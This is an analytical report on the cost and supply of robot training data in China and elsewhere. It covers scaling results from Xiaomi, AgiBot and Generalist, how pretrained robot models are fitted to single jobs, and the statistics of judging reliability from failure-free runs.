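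| Change from the example | Cost per usable hour (yuan) |
|---|---|
| None | 906 |
| Capture costs half as much | 828 |
| Processing costs half as much | 531 |
| The platform accepts 50% | 1,000 |
| The platform accepts 10% | 2,000 |
| The customer accepts 50% | 1,450 |

The customer's acceptance rate has the largest effect on what an hour costs, because the supplier has already paid to produce each hour the customer rejects. Processing cost has the next largest effect. Cheaper cameras and lower wages make little difference, though they get much of the attention. A supplier would do better to have the customer approve a small finished batch before processing the rest.

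By the same formula, at a price of 300 yuan and with both acceptance rates at 80%, a supplier of ordinary video loses money if processing costs more than 115 yuan an hour, so the processing has to be automatic.

The robot and its operator are the main cost of teleoperation. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, published by the newsletter insidecm in July 2026, puts them at about 440 to 530 yuan a day together. The manufacturer Leju sold its humanoids for an average of 308,100 yuan each, or 281 yuan a day over three years. An operator earns 21 to 26 yuan an hour for a shift of 7.5 to 9.5 hours. The cost per usable hour then depends on how much usable data they produce a day.

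| Usable data per robot per day | Basis | Yuan per usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 minutes | Average for AgiBot's whole centre over nine months | 3,990–4,800 |
| 36 minutes | One busy station at the same centre | 740–890 |
| 0.9–1.5 hours | The centre's reported daily output, at 10.7 seconds per trajectory | 290–590 |
| 2–3 hours | General estimate for an eight-hour shift | 150–260 |

insidecm calculated the costs in the top two rows and concluded that Chinese centres may be selling data below cost. The top row is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that AgiBot had recorded only about as many trajectories as it reported in total, and that every idle robot had a paid operator beside it. The bottom row comes from public information rather than from a centre's accounts. None of the rows include rent, labelling or quality checks. To cover just the robot and the operator at 500 yuan an hour,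 a centre needs about an hour of usable data from each robot every day.

An investor should therefore ask a centre for its usable hours per robot per day, averaged over several months, because the output of its best station can make the business look several times more productive than it is. Selling equipment is less risky than selling data. Data collection accounted for about 45% of Leju's humanoid revenue in 2025, and Leju gets paid for a robot even if the buyer never sells any data.

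### Why good data stays scarce

A recording made for one customer may be of little use to another. EconoTimes, citing ChinaTalk, reports that buyers specify details such as lighting, backgrounds and particular movements. Contracts may also forbid the supplier to sell the footage to anyone else, so a single buyer has to cover the whole cost. Suppliers have little bargaining power to refuse these terms.

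Technical differences have a similar effect even without a contract. 降噪NoNoise notes that a trajectory made for one robot may need conversion for another, or be useless to it. Even the same video has to be adapted for different customers. Yuan's customers asked for different file formats, aspect ratios and resolutions, and some changed their requirements after delivery. Yuan could list about 30 such details, each of which could introduce errors. Chinese organisations have begun to write standards, and shared formats would remove part of this work, but they would not remove physical differences between robots, such as the number of joints.

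Staged rooms are another cause. In Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026), robot makers say the quality of suppliers' data is inconsistent. Zhang Yufeng, who runs the robotics company Unbounded Dynamics, said that collection centres lack the "complexity of actual factories and commercial settings". In a model laundry, a towel starts in the basket where the last collector put it, while in a working laundry it may be wet or tangled in a sheet. Recording in real workplaces isn't sufficient by itself, however. Yuan considers 100,000 hours of recordings from 10 to 50 factories highly repetitive and of little extra value for training.

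Finding a new place to film also takes more effort than filming another hour in an old one, but footage priced by the hour earns the same either way. This helps explain why volume has grown faster than quality. 易 expects a price war over common household footage, while data on difficult work, rare settings or touch could sell at a premium.

Some developers collect data themselves instead of buying it. Figure tried outside suppliers, but their data rarely met its needs for scale, variety and quality together, so it built its Index app. 降噪NoNoise reports that Figure had paid the people filming for it $15 million by September 2026. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics also collects most of its own data. Its software processes each day's recordings overnight, and the centre can deliver them to outside customers the next day.

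### The data sellers

Scale AI built its business on labelling data for language and vision models before it moved into robotics. Its robot datasets come with labels for the goal of a task, the sequence of steps and the point where an attempt failed. Ben Levin, who runs this part of the company, told IBM that no single robotics company can generate enough data, so working with a large supplier reduces costs. Costs fall only if several customers can use the same recordings.

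XDOF's open recordings let a buyer inspect the data before deciding whether more of the same kind would help.

Maxinsights, in Silicon Valley, has grown fastest. Its founder, Yuan Yuguang, says in TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* (roughly, "A conversation with Maxinsights") that the company's first order for first-person video, in 2025, was for 200 hours. By November 2026 it had nearly two million hours and could collect up to 450,000 a month through 4,000 collectors. Each collector would have to record about 113 hours a month, which is plausible for people who do it as a job. Yuan forecasts annual recurring revenue of about $250 million for 2026, up from about $1 million in revenue the year before.

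If Maxinsights collected at its peak rate all year and sold every hour once, that revenue would come to $46 an hour, or about 330 yuan, slightly above the top Chinese price for data gathered without a robot. The actual average could be higher, because the company hasn't run at its peak all year, or lower if it sells the same hours to several customers.

Forecasts of the whole market are less certain. 易 reports that the brokerage Zheshang Securities expects sales of robot data to grow from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174.1 billion in 2030. Maxinsights' forecast alone equals more than three-quarters of the 2026 figure, so the brokerage has either left out much of the market outside China or underestimated it. The 2030 figure also assumes that demand will grow enormously while prices fall.

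Yuan Yuguang told an interviewer that the share of raw footage Maxinsights rejects is hard to determine, because rejected footage is reprocessed and may pass later. The company grades its data by confidence and matches the grades to customers' requirements. A buyer should ask how many of the two million hours are in the grade it needs.

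## How much improvement more data buys

Developers use scaling curves to judge whether the next batch of recordings is worth its price. A scaling curve shows how performance changes as developers increase one input, usually the amount of training data or the number of parameters. To draw one for data, they train the same model several times on different amounts of data and give every version the same test.

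### How to read a scaling curve

Suppose a company trains one towel-folding model on 1,000 hours of recordings and another on 10,000, and the success rate rises from 40% to 60%. If the extra hours came from new laundries, the gain may be due to the new locations rather than the number of hours. If the second model also trained for ten times as long, some of the gain may be due to the extra computation. A reader therefore has to check what else changed besides the number of hours.

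The apparent benefit of more data depends just as much on how performance is measured. Prediction error is the average gap between the movements a model predicts and the ones a person made, in recordings not used for training. It is precise and easy to calculate, but a gripper that closes two millimetres short of a towel adds very little to the error and still misses the towel. The success rate on a real robot is closer to what a customer pays for, but it varies by chance, especially over a small number of attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 50% has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below 40% or above 60% in 20 attempts.

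Many curves of prediction error follow a power law. Generalist fitted one to GEN-0, its model of November 2025 and the predecessor of GEN-1:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$D$ is the number of pretraining trajectories, $L$ is the prediction error on a particular job after post-training, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that depend on the job. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, a doubling would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

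Generalist pretrained versions of GEN-0 on different portions of its collection, then post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks. Prediction error fell on all 16 as pretraining data increased. The company fitted a curve to these results and uses it to forecast the error on clothes handling with a billion trajectories, but prediction error doesn't measure how many shirts the robot would hang correctly. In blind tests on real robots, more pretraining also raised the average success rate when the models had only 5.6 hours of task data. The best models were trained on all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data, and some reached a 99% success rate.

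A model may stop improving with more data because it is too small. Generalist's GEN-0 models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six and seven billion kept improving as they were trained on more of the same data. This suggests that data still limits robotics, although Generalist headed the description of its 270,000-hour collection "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

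### Xiaomi's tests in unfamiliar rooms

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* measures prediction error and success on real robots. Xiaomi pretrained its five-billion-parameter model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of handheld gripper data. For comparison, it also used a vision-language model that had never trained on movements. All versions then received the same post-training and attempted four chores: putting away shoes, packing a bag, tidying a table and tidying a sofa. The post-training data included these chores, but not the rooms or objects in the tests.

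| Handheld gripper data in pretraining | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours of data added 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 added 22. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added only six. At the Chinese market price of 100 to 300 yuan an hour for data gathered without a robot, those 10,000 hours would cost 1 to 3 million yuan, or roughly 170,000 to 500,000 yuan per point. The next doubling would cost twice as much. Xiaomi sees no sign that the benefit is running out, and more data does still help, but the gain per hour is shrinking.

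The results look more hopeful when measured by failure rate. As the training data grew from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell from 47% to 25%, or by about 19% with each doubling. If that rate held, the robot would reach 90% success at around 400,000 hours and 95% at around 4 million. By one estimate, home use requires 95%. These projections are rough guesses based on a few data points from four chores.

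The curve also stops at 20,000 hours of data because Xiaomi limited these tests to save computing, although its final model used more than 100,000 hours. If the failure trend continued, a model pretrained on the full collection would score about 85% on the same chores, but Xiaomi reports no such test.

The gains varied widely between chores. The robot never managed to put the shoes away without pretraining on movements, but it succeeded in 75% of attempts after pretraining on 20,000 hours of movement data. Xiaomi found that performance improved most on chores involving a lot of physical contact.

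With 2,500 and 5,000 hours of data, the prediction error on held-out recordings first fell and then rose as training continued. This is overfitting, in which a model starts to memorise its examples instead of learning what they have in common. Xiaomi stopped those two runs early. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours, the error kept falling throughout training.

Xiaomi also varied the size of the model while keeping the data at 20,000 hours. The success rate was 61% for the version it calls 2B (for 2 billion parameters), 75% for 5B and 79% for 10B. Prediction error changed less with model size than with data, so Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck. The robot tests support this less clearly. Going from 2B to 5B roughly doubled the model's size and added 14 points to the success rate, more than twice the gain from the last doubling of data, while going from 5B to 10B added four points.

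Pretraining can also reduce the amount of data a new job needs. Xiaomi fine-tuned its finished model on four jobs that were not in its own robot data: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. With nine hours of recordings per job, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts, while π0.5 succeeded in 40% with the same recordings. The gap was widest on jobs that needed fine finger work or a moving base. In refilling the printer, which involves handling floppy sheets of paper, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 70% of attempts and the better of the two comparison models succeeded in 20%. Each model made only ten attempts per job, and the models differ in design as well as in pretraining, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the 100,000 hours of pretraining data.

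### A hundred tasks on two robots

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. AgiBot's world-action model has one part that predicts the scene and another that infers the movements. The researchers trained versions on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of data, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. They tested every version on 100 short tasks, from closing a drawer to pulling a zip, in scenes and with objects that were not in the training data. No version was fine-tuned for the tests.

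| Training data | G1-OP robot | G2-90D robot |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

Each figure is the success rate over 1,000 attempts, so chance should move it by only a point or two. The G1-OP supplied more than half of the training data and the G2-90D less than 2%, so the second column of results mostly measures how well data from other robots transfers to the G2-90D. On that robot, the number of tasks with at least one success in ten attempts rose from 24 to 72.

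These rates are much lower than Xiaomi's, but the tests are not comparable. Xiaomi's four chores were in its post-training data, whereas AgiBot's hundred tasks include skills its robots had hardly practised.

The models given more data in the table probably also received more computing, because each trained until it had gone through its data once or reached a time limit. All four versions began with the same two parts, which AgiBot had already pretrained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot movements. The table therefore shows the effect of adding data in the last stage of training, when the two parts are trained to work together. A model trained on 300 hours in total would probably do far worse than the 300-hour version in the table.

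### Extending the line to 90%

Success on the G2-90D rose by 17.7 points as the data grew from 300 to 30,000 hours. That is 6.6 doublings, or about 2.7 points per doubling. Reaching 90% would take another 58.9 points. At the same rate, that would require about 22 more doublings, or some 130 billion hours of data, which a single robot would need about 15 million years to record.

Nobody should plan around that figure, because other reasonable assumptions give very different ones.

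| Assumption | Robot | Hours needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The average gain per doubling continues | G2-90D | 130 billion |
| The average gain per doubling continues | G1-OP | 75 million |
| The gain per doubling between 5,000 and 30,000 hours continues | G1-OP | 4 million |
| Success rises with data as it does from one skill to another | G1-OP | 540,000 |

The last row uses a relationship that AgiBot found between skills. The researchers sorted their recordings into groups such as wiping, pouring and stacking, and compared the hours of each with the success rate of the 30,000-hour model. They expressed the success rate $p$ as a logit:

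$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Fitting a straight line to the logits of the success rates, rather than to the rates themselves, keeps predictions below 100%. Across 19 groups, a tenfold increase in hours of data was associated with an increase of 1.94 in the logit. Raising the success rate from 44.1% to 90% means increasing the logit by 2.43, which would take about 18 times as much data if this relationship holds.

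This estimate is probably too optimistic, because skills with many recordings, such as picking things up, may also be easier. When AgiBot increased the whole dataset, the logit of the G1-OP's average success rate rose by about 0.67 for each tenfold increase, a third of the estimated rise.

An average over 100 tasks also combines curves with very different shapes. The robot never straightened an object when trained on 300, 1,200 or 5,000 hours of data, but succeeded in 30% of attempts with 30,000 hours. A forecast based on the first three results would have shown no progress. With zips, neither robot succeeded once in 240 attempts. The recordings contained only 16.4 hours of pulling zips in total, so more data in the same proportions would add very few examples.

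A buyer can do better by looking at which skills lack data. AgiBot had 824 hours of wiping, and the G1-OP succeeded at 76.7% of wiping attempts. It had only 65 hours of sweeping, a similar motion, and succeeded at 3.3%. Reaching 824 hours of sweeping would take about 350,000 more hours of recording if the whole collection were enlarged, but about 760 if only sweeping were recorded. Sweeping may also be harder than wiping for other reasons, but a 760-hour trial is cheap enough to test whether more data helps.

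### Variety and repetition

Researchers found early on that hours alone are a poor measure of a dataset. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 test runs on real robots. The researchers trained policies for single tasks and varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. Performance with new objects in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same place or with the same object helped up to a point, then made hardly any difference.

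This may not apply equally to every kind of variety, since new scenery hardly helped in the Allen Institute's simulation study.

More data can help or hurt, depending on what it contains. Demonstrations that Zhao and colleagues collected through a browser improved π0.5, while the same amount of other simulated data made it much worse. The researchers also trained versions on a quarter and half of their data, keeping the number of training steps the same, which AgiBot didn't do. Success rose from 83.9% without the extra data to 84.7% with a quarter of it, 85.7% with half and 88.8% with all. But in tests with the camera moved, success fell from 77.5% with a quarter of the data to 68.8% with half, then rose to 83.8% with all of it.

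Generalist also concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It compared eight pretraining datasets from three suppliers, ranging from recordings of specific tasks to recordings of people doing whatever they liked. On tasks that required dexterity, the worst dataset led to about 5% more prediction error than the best. Combining two types of recording from one supplier gave a higher error than either type alone, although another measure ranked the combination first. Generalist doesn't state the hours in each dataset, so these figures can't show that quality outweighs volume. The differences between datasets are still a good reason for a buyer to test a sample from each supplier before choosing one.

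In EgoScale and GR00T 2, performance also improves with more first-person video, but a buyer can't use those results to estimate the value of gripper data.

### How far robots still have to go

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much robot models have left to learn. RoboCasa365 simulates household tasks in more than 2,500 kitchens. It tests single skills, combinations of skills that appear in the training data, and combinations that don't. RoboDojo tests precision, memory and long sequences of steps, among other things, in 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot.

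In July 2026, Xiaomi's model led both the RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo benchmarks. On RoboCasa365, it succeeded in 80.2% of single-skill attempts, 57.1% of familiar combinations of skills and 32.1% of unfamiliar ones. Part of the drop occurs because errors compound over several steps. A robot that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps in a row only 33% of the time. On RoboDojo, the model succeeded in 13.93% of attempts.

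Other systems have since beaten both results by a wide margin, and the best of them use no robot demonstrations. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) connected the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to a simulated robot. GPT-6 Astra writes short programs that locate objects, check whether a movement is possible and then carry it out. In some tests it also received about a page of advice on each task, which another AI system drafted from records of earlier runs.

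| System | RoboCasa365, unfamiliar combinations | RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 32.1% | 13.9% |
| HexaShell without advice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| HexaShell with advice | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Advice makes the "unfamiliar" combinations partly familiar, so 61.0% is the fairer figure to compare with Xiaomi's. Gao and colleagues also ran fewer attempts than the official tests require. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) reports 56.3% on these combinations after fine-tuning on the 50 test tasks, so its score is not directly comparable with those of models that had not practised the tasks.

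General-purpose models can also improve a robot policy without retraining it. In *Body and Soul* (2026), Xiaomi's model completed 115 of 200 RoboCasa365 tasks on its own and 141 with GPT-6 Astra supervising it. Half of the net gain came from unfamiliar combinations. Buying enough recordings to get the same 13-percentage-point improvement could be far more expensive than adding a supervisor.

These results suggest that much of the remaining difficulty on such benchmarks lies in physical movement rather than in deciding what to do. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a direct test of this on RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts when it controlled the arms through the benchmark's standard interface, and in 76.2% when it could move the objects directly, without an arm. With the arms, it usually chose the right object and destination but missed a grasp by a few millimetres,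 dropped the object or hit the rim of a container. Better measurements and checks on each movement raised its success with the arms to 59.2%, still without any demonstrations.

Recordings may matter more where a robot can't wait for the model to compute its next action. HexaShell and Auriga both pause the simulation during that computation, which is impossible in the real world. Most of HexaShell's remaining failures in simulation came from grasps that slipped, which written advice could not fix. On real robots, HexaShell succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts across nine tasks. The models are also expensive to run. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of GPT-6 Astra at $0.54 for each single-skill RoboCasa365 task it completed and $1.25 for each task that combined skills. At those prices, a robot that folds a few hundred towels a day could cost more to run than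 employing the person it replaces.

Learned policies perform worse on physical robots than in simulation. *RoboDojo* (2026) includes tests on three physical two-armed robots. In July, Xiaomi's previous model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, succeeded in 3.9% of attempts in these tests and failed every attempt on one of the robots.

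## Fitting a pretrained model to one job

Few customers need a robot that can attempt a hundred tasks. A packaging plant may only want a robot that folds the plant's boxes, and it can get one by post-training a pretrained model on that job. The usual procedure is to define what counts as success, record demonstrations, post-train the model, let the robot practise and then test it in long runs.

### Defining success and recording the job

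The definition of success has to cover time and mistakes as well as the end state. Amin and colleagues trained a robot to assemble boxes for a factory, and it had to turn a flat sheet into a finished, stacked box within 600 seconds. Most of its failures came from running out of time. For espresso the limit was 200 seconds, and dropping the filter holder or spilling coffee also counted as failure. Writing the definition requires no recordings, but every later label depends on it. If it is vague, two reviewers will mark the same fold differently.

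A developer can then use a few demonstrations to check how well the pretrained model already fits the job. Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026), in *FlowEval*, propose a test for models that use flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement. The test gives the model an image from a successful demonstration and some random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, and compares the direction the model predicts, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$, with the direction to the recorded movement, $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$:

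$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{u}} \cdot \mathbf{u}}{\|\hat{\mathbf{u}}\|\,\|\mathbf{u}\|}$$

A value of 1 means the two directions are identical. The researchers computed these scores for 17 simulated tasks, then fine-tuned π0.5 and GR00T models on 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations of each task. The scores correlated with how much the extra demonstrations helped, so the test is useful for ranking jobs by difficulty, but a customer can't use it to determine how many demonstrations to order.

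Published estimates of how much data fine-tuning requires differ widely. *Vision-Language-Action Models* cites several projects that taught a new task with about 50 demonstrations. Physical Intelligence found in early 2025 that 1 to 20 hours of data were enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks. According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, from August 2026, a robust policy for even a moderately complex task requires tens to hundreds of hours of data recorded in the conditions where the robot will work.

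Much of the difference probably comes from how much the job varies. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a policy trained on 43 demonstrations inside a small taped area put down a cube successfully in 10 of 10 attempts. An earlier policy, trained on 51 demonstrations spread over a wider area, succeeded in 8 of 20. A customer who can fit a guide that holds the cardboard in the same place each time may therefore need far fewer demonstrations. These should still use the customer's own boxes, including bent ones, because the robot will have to handle them.

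Robot policies trained on too few demonstrations often miss their grasps. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four kinds of policy on a cheap robot arm and reports that some models trained on small datasets failed because they missed the ball they had to pick up.

### Post-training and practice

Post-training needs no further recordings, but its failures can look like a shortage of them. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, one policy scored zero with the standard settings and 5 out of 10 with a different learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When Zhang and colleagues trained one GR00T model on 500 demonstrations per task, 29.4% of their runs collapsed, but almost none did with 50 or 150.

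Prediction error is a poor guide to when to stop training. In *Practice Is Not Free*, the error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.26 to 0.30 between 20,000 and 70,000 training steps, the usual sign of overfitting. Over the same period, the robot went from reaching for the cube without grasping it to finishing the task unaided. Overfitting does little harm when the cube, table and tray never change. The developer should save several versions during training and choose between them by testing them on the robot.

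Practice can then remove particular faults, but this takes many attempts. Amin and colleagues had a policy that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They laid the shirt in a position that tended to trigger the mistake, recorded 600 attempts, retrained the policy, and recorded 600 more. The final policy succeeded in 97% of attempts. With a limit of 200 seconds each, the 1,200 attempts took up to 67 hours of robot time to correct one fault on one shirt. *Vision-Language-Action Models* recommends this kind of training only where the robot can safely make many attempts by itself.

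Practice also exposes gaps in the demonstrations. The cube policy worked when a person started it, but it failed on all five attempts in an automatic loop. Every demonstration had begun with the arm in its home position, while each attempt in the loop began wherever the last one had ended.

Developers usually repeat the cycle of recording, training and testing several times. Almond, an early user of Physical Intelligence's fine-tuning service, needed four days of this before its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of spacers used in the same model of robot. Other users had trouble with inside-out garments, ingredients that fell out of the scoop and parts that landed in the wrong position. These examples show that customers can fine-tune a model themselves, but Physical Intelligence gives no success rates for the jobs, so it is unclear how reliable the results are.

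### Testing in long runs

Problems that build up over a shift do not appear in a short trial where a person tidies up between attempts. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes a better test, in which the robot repeats its task for a period fixed in advance, typically an hour, so nobody can end the run just before a failure. If the robot exceeds the time limit for one cycle, or an operator has to stop it, the tester records an intervention, resets the robot and lets the run continue. The test measures how many cycles the robot finishes per hour and how long it works without help.

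A robot that works without error for an hour may still have faults that occur once a day. The test should also use boxes from a normal delivery rather than a specially selected stack.

### GEN-1

GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026, has the strongest published result for this kind of adaptation. Its half a million hours of pretraining data included no robot data, so the model had to learn both the job and the robot's body from about one hour of robot data per job. Its average success rate was 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining.

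| Job | GEN-1 | GEN-0 | GEN-0 without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| Folding boxes | 99% | 81% | 13% |
| Packing phones | 99% | 62% | 42% |

The averages of these three rows are exactly the 99%, 64% and 19% that Generalist quotes, so those figures appear to come from three jobs. The rise from 19% to 64% is better evidence for pretraining, because the rise from 64% to 99% came not only from more data and computing but also from new training methods, human guidance and learning from the robot's own experience. Generalist doesn't say whether the hour of robot data includes that experience.

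GEN-1 folded a box in 12.1 seconds, while GEN-0 and π0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. Timing ran only from when the robot touched the box to fold it until the fold was complete, so a full cycle takes longer. GEN-1 packed a phone in 15.5 seconds, 2.8 times as fast as GEN-0. Generalist says GEN-1 can work faster than its demonstrations, and partly credits pretraining on data from people moving at normal speed.

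The company also filmed GEN-1 working for long periods without human intervention. The model folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed more than 100 phones, folded 200 boxes, serviced more than 200 vacuum cleaners and packed more than 1,800 blocks. It also sorted car parts into kits for over an hour.

Generalist says that some tasks it tried did not reach a 99% success rate, and that some jobs would need higher success rates or speeds than GEN-1 offers. The model also improvises, for example by shaking a bag to settle an object inside it. This helps it recover from accidents, but Generalist acknowledges that improvising can be a liability, because customers also care about what the robot must not do.

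### What a run without failures shows

A run like these puts a lower limit on the success rate. If a robot succeeds in each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts don't affect one another, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. The limit is the value of $p$ at which a flawless run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

A robot with a success rate below 96.6% would complete 86 shirts without a failure less than one time in twenty, since $0.05^{1/86}$ is 0.966. The run therefore supports a success rate of at least 96.6% with 95% confidence.

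| Run without a failure | Success rate is above about |
|---|---|
| 86 shirts | 96.6% |
| 100 phones | 97.0% |
| 200 boxes | 98.5% |
| 1,800 blocks | 99.8% |

After $n$ flawless attempts, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$, so 200 boxes give a limit of 1.5%. Supporting a 99% success rate takes 299 flawless attempts, and supporting 99.9% takes 2,995. The box run is therefore consistent with Generalist's 99% but doesn't establish it on its own.

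A robot that succeeds on 99% of boxes would fold 200 in a row in only about 13% of runs. Either the true rate is higher, the run was lucky, or the robot made mistakes that nobody stepped in to correct. A run "without intervention" can still include failures, because the robot can add a badly folded box to the stack and carry on, so a buyer should have someone inspect every box.

The formula doesn't hold if the company shows only its best run. A robot that folds 96% of shirts successfully has about a 3% chance of folding 86 in a row. If the company films ten runs of 86 shirts, the chance that at least one is flawless rises to 26%. The buyer needs to know how many runs the company filmed and when it decided how long each would last.

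The formula also assumes that the attempts are alike and independent. If two hundred boxes from one delivery all have the same stiffness and fold lines, the run is weak evidence about the next delivery. Attempts can also affect each other, as they did when the cube policy had to start from wherever the previous attempt had left the arm. A run of 1,800 nearly identical blocks is good evidence about those blocks on that table, but it can't support a 99.8% success rate for packing in general.

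### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published four months after GEN-1, describes a model that needs less data for each new task. It can attempt a task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without any retraining. A person does the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, and the recording of images and movements goes into the model's 30-second memory. The rest of the memory holds what the robot is seeing now, and the model continues the sequence with its own movements. This is in-context learning, which language models already do when a user includes an example in a prompt.

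On ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts. After ten adjustments to its parameters, using five minutes of data per task (about 50 demonstrations), the average rose to 83%. With one adjustment on one minute of data, the model scored 66.5% on a single task. Earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of adjustments.

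Ten adjustments changed the parameters by less than 0.15%. Generalist concludes that the training mostly brings out a skill the model had nearly learned already. By the same reasoning, one demonstration will help much less with a task very different from anything in the pretraining data. Jim Fan of NVIDIA makes this point in Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (roughly, "GEN-1.5 brings important progress"). The article adds that nobody yet knows how well the method works with complicated soft objects or long tasks. Generalist says skills learned this way are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

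Light training also preserves behaviours that a customer may not want. After being trained to put one block into one bowl, the model sometimes sorted several blocks by colour, which would be an error on a packing line.

Skild's S1, also from August 2026, handles longer tasks. Its prompt is a video, up to ten minutes long, of a person doing the job. In one test, staff recorded a single first-person video of someone potting a plant. The robot began the task 11 minutes after recording started, which was half the time it had taken to set up the scene.

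To measure the benefit, Skild AI trained two versions of a model on the same data, one that takes instructions from video and one that takes them from language. With 100,000 hours of pretraining data, the video version succeeded at 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks and the language version at 9%. Whenever the robot failed a step, a person corrected the failure before the next one, so these rates don't measure how often the robot could finish a whole task unaided. If each step succeeded 66% of the time independently, it would finish a ten-step task in fewer than 2% of attempts. Real steps are not independent, but the share of whole tasks completed unaided is almost certainly well below 66%.

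Skild also post-trained the language version on the unfamiliar tasks. It needed roughly 380 demonstrations to match the video version's result with one, and with 2,000 its success rate reached 86%. One demonstration is therefore an easy way to start, but more recordings of the job itself still raise the success rate considerably. Skild expects the advantage of these additional recordings to shrink as pretraining grows.

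Not every customer can use these shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues point out that in-context learning has so far required the robot and its movement format to match those used in pretraining. A factory with an unusual robot arm would probably have to fine-tune the model.

### Where the shortage moves

If an hour of robot data is enough for a simple job, the data for each new job is no longer the main expense. At Chinese market prices, an hour of teleoperation costs 500 to 1,000 yuan. The half a million hours behind GEN-1, about 140 times as many as in the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, would cost 50 to 150 million yuan at the rate for data gathered without a robot. A small company can afford the hour of teleoperation but not the pretraining data, so it has to use a model that someone else has pretrained, and the range of that pretraining largely determines which jobs the company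 can add cheaply. A data supplier therefore has more reason to record unfamiliar kinds of work than another thousand hours of folding boxes. Jobs that vary a lot may still need the tens to hundreds of hours that Skild estimates.

Demonstrations also include too few rare events. Suppose that two sheets of cardboard stick together once in every 1,000 boxes, and that each demonstration takes 30 seconds. An hour of recording covers 120 boxes and has only an 11% chance of including the fault. Waiting for 20 examples would take about 167 hours. Staff can instead glue sheets together and record what to do, much as Amin and colleagues arranged the shirt to trigger the wrong fold, but they can do this only for faults they have thought of.

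Broad pretraining may teach a robot to recover from some mistakes. Fan suspects that GEN-1.5 learned to do so because its recordings show people fumbling and trying again. If so, a supplier who cuts out every fumble makes the data worse for pretraining, even though hesitant demonstrations can ruin a policy in post-training. No pretraining data will include faults specific to one machine or one kind of cardboard, and the robot will first encounter many of them during paid work.

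## Which paid jobs robots can do and where data sets the limit

Customers pay a robot company for finished work, such as folded boxes or clean floors. Whether the deal makes sense depends on how often the robot succeeds, how fast it works and how often a person has to step in.

### Reliability and speed

Generalist's GEN-1, which has a 99% success rate, folds a box in about 12 seconds. A robot that kept up that pace would fold 300 boxes an hour and get three of them wrong, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. At 95% it would fail every four minutes, and at 99.9% every three hours and 20 minutes. (The 12 seconds cover only the folding, so on a real line both the boxes and the failures would come more slowly.)

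How much a failure matters depends on what happens next. If the robot detects a bad fold and redoes it, the customer loses 12 seconds. If the box jams the line, someone has to walk over and clear it. A bad box that nobody notices may cost more than the robot earns that day.

Long jobs are harder, because any failed step can ruin them. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 20-step job 82% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it only 36% of the time. To complete the job 99% of the time, a robot would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time.

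Recovery changes this a great deal. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failed steps. Its effective success rate per step is then

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,r$$

With $p$ at 95% and $r$ at 80%, $p'$ is 99%, and the success rate of the 20-step job rises from 36% to 82% even though first attempts succeed no more often. Buyers of training data for long jobs therefore have good reason to pay extra for recordings of recoveries from failed attempts.

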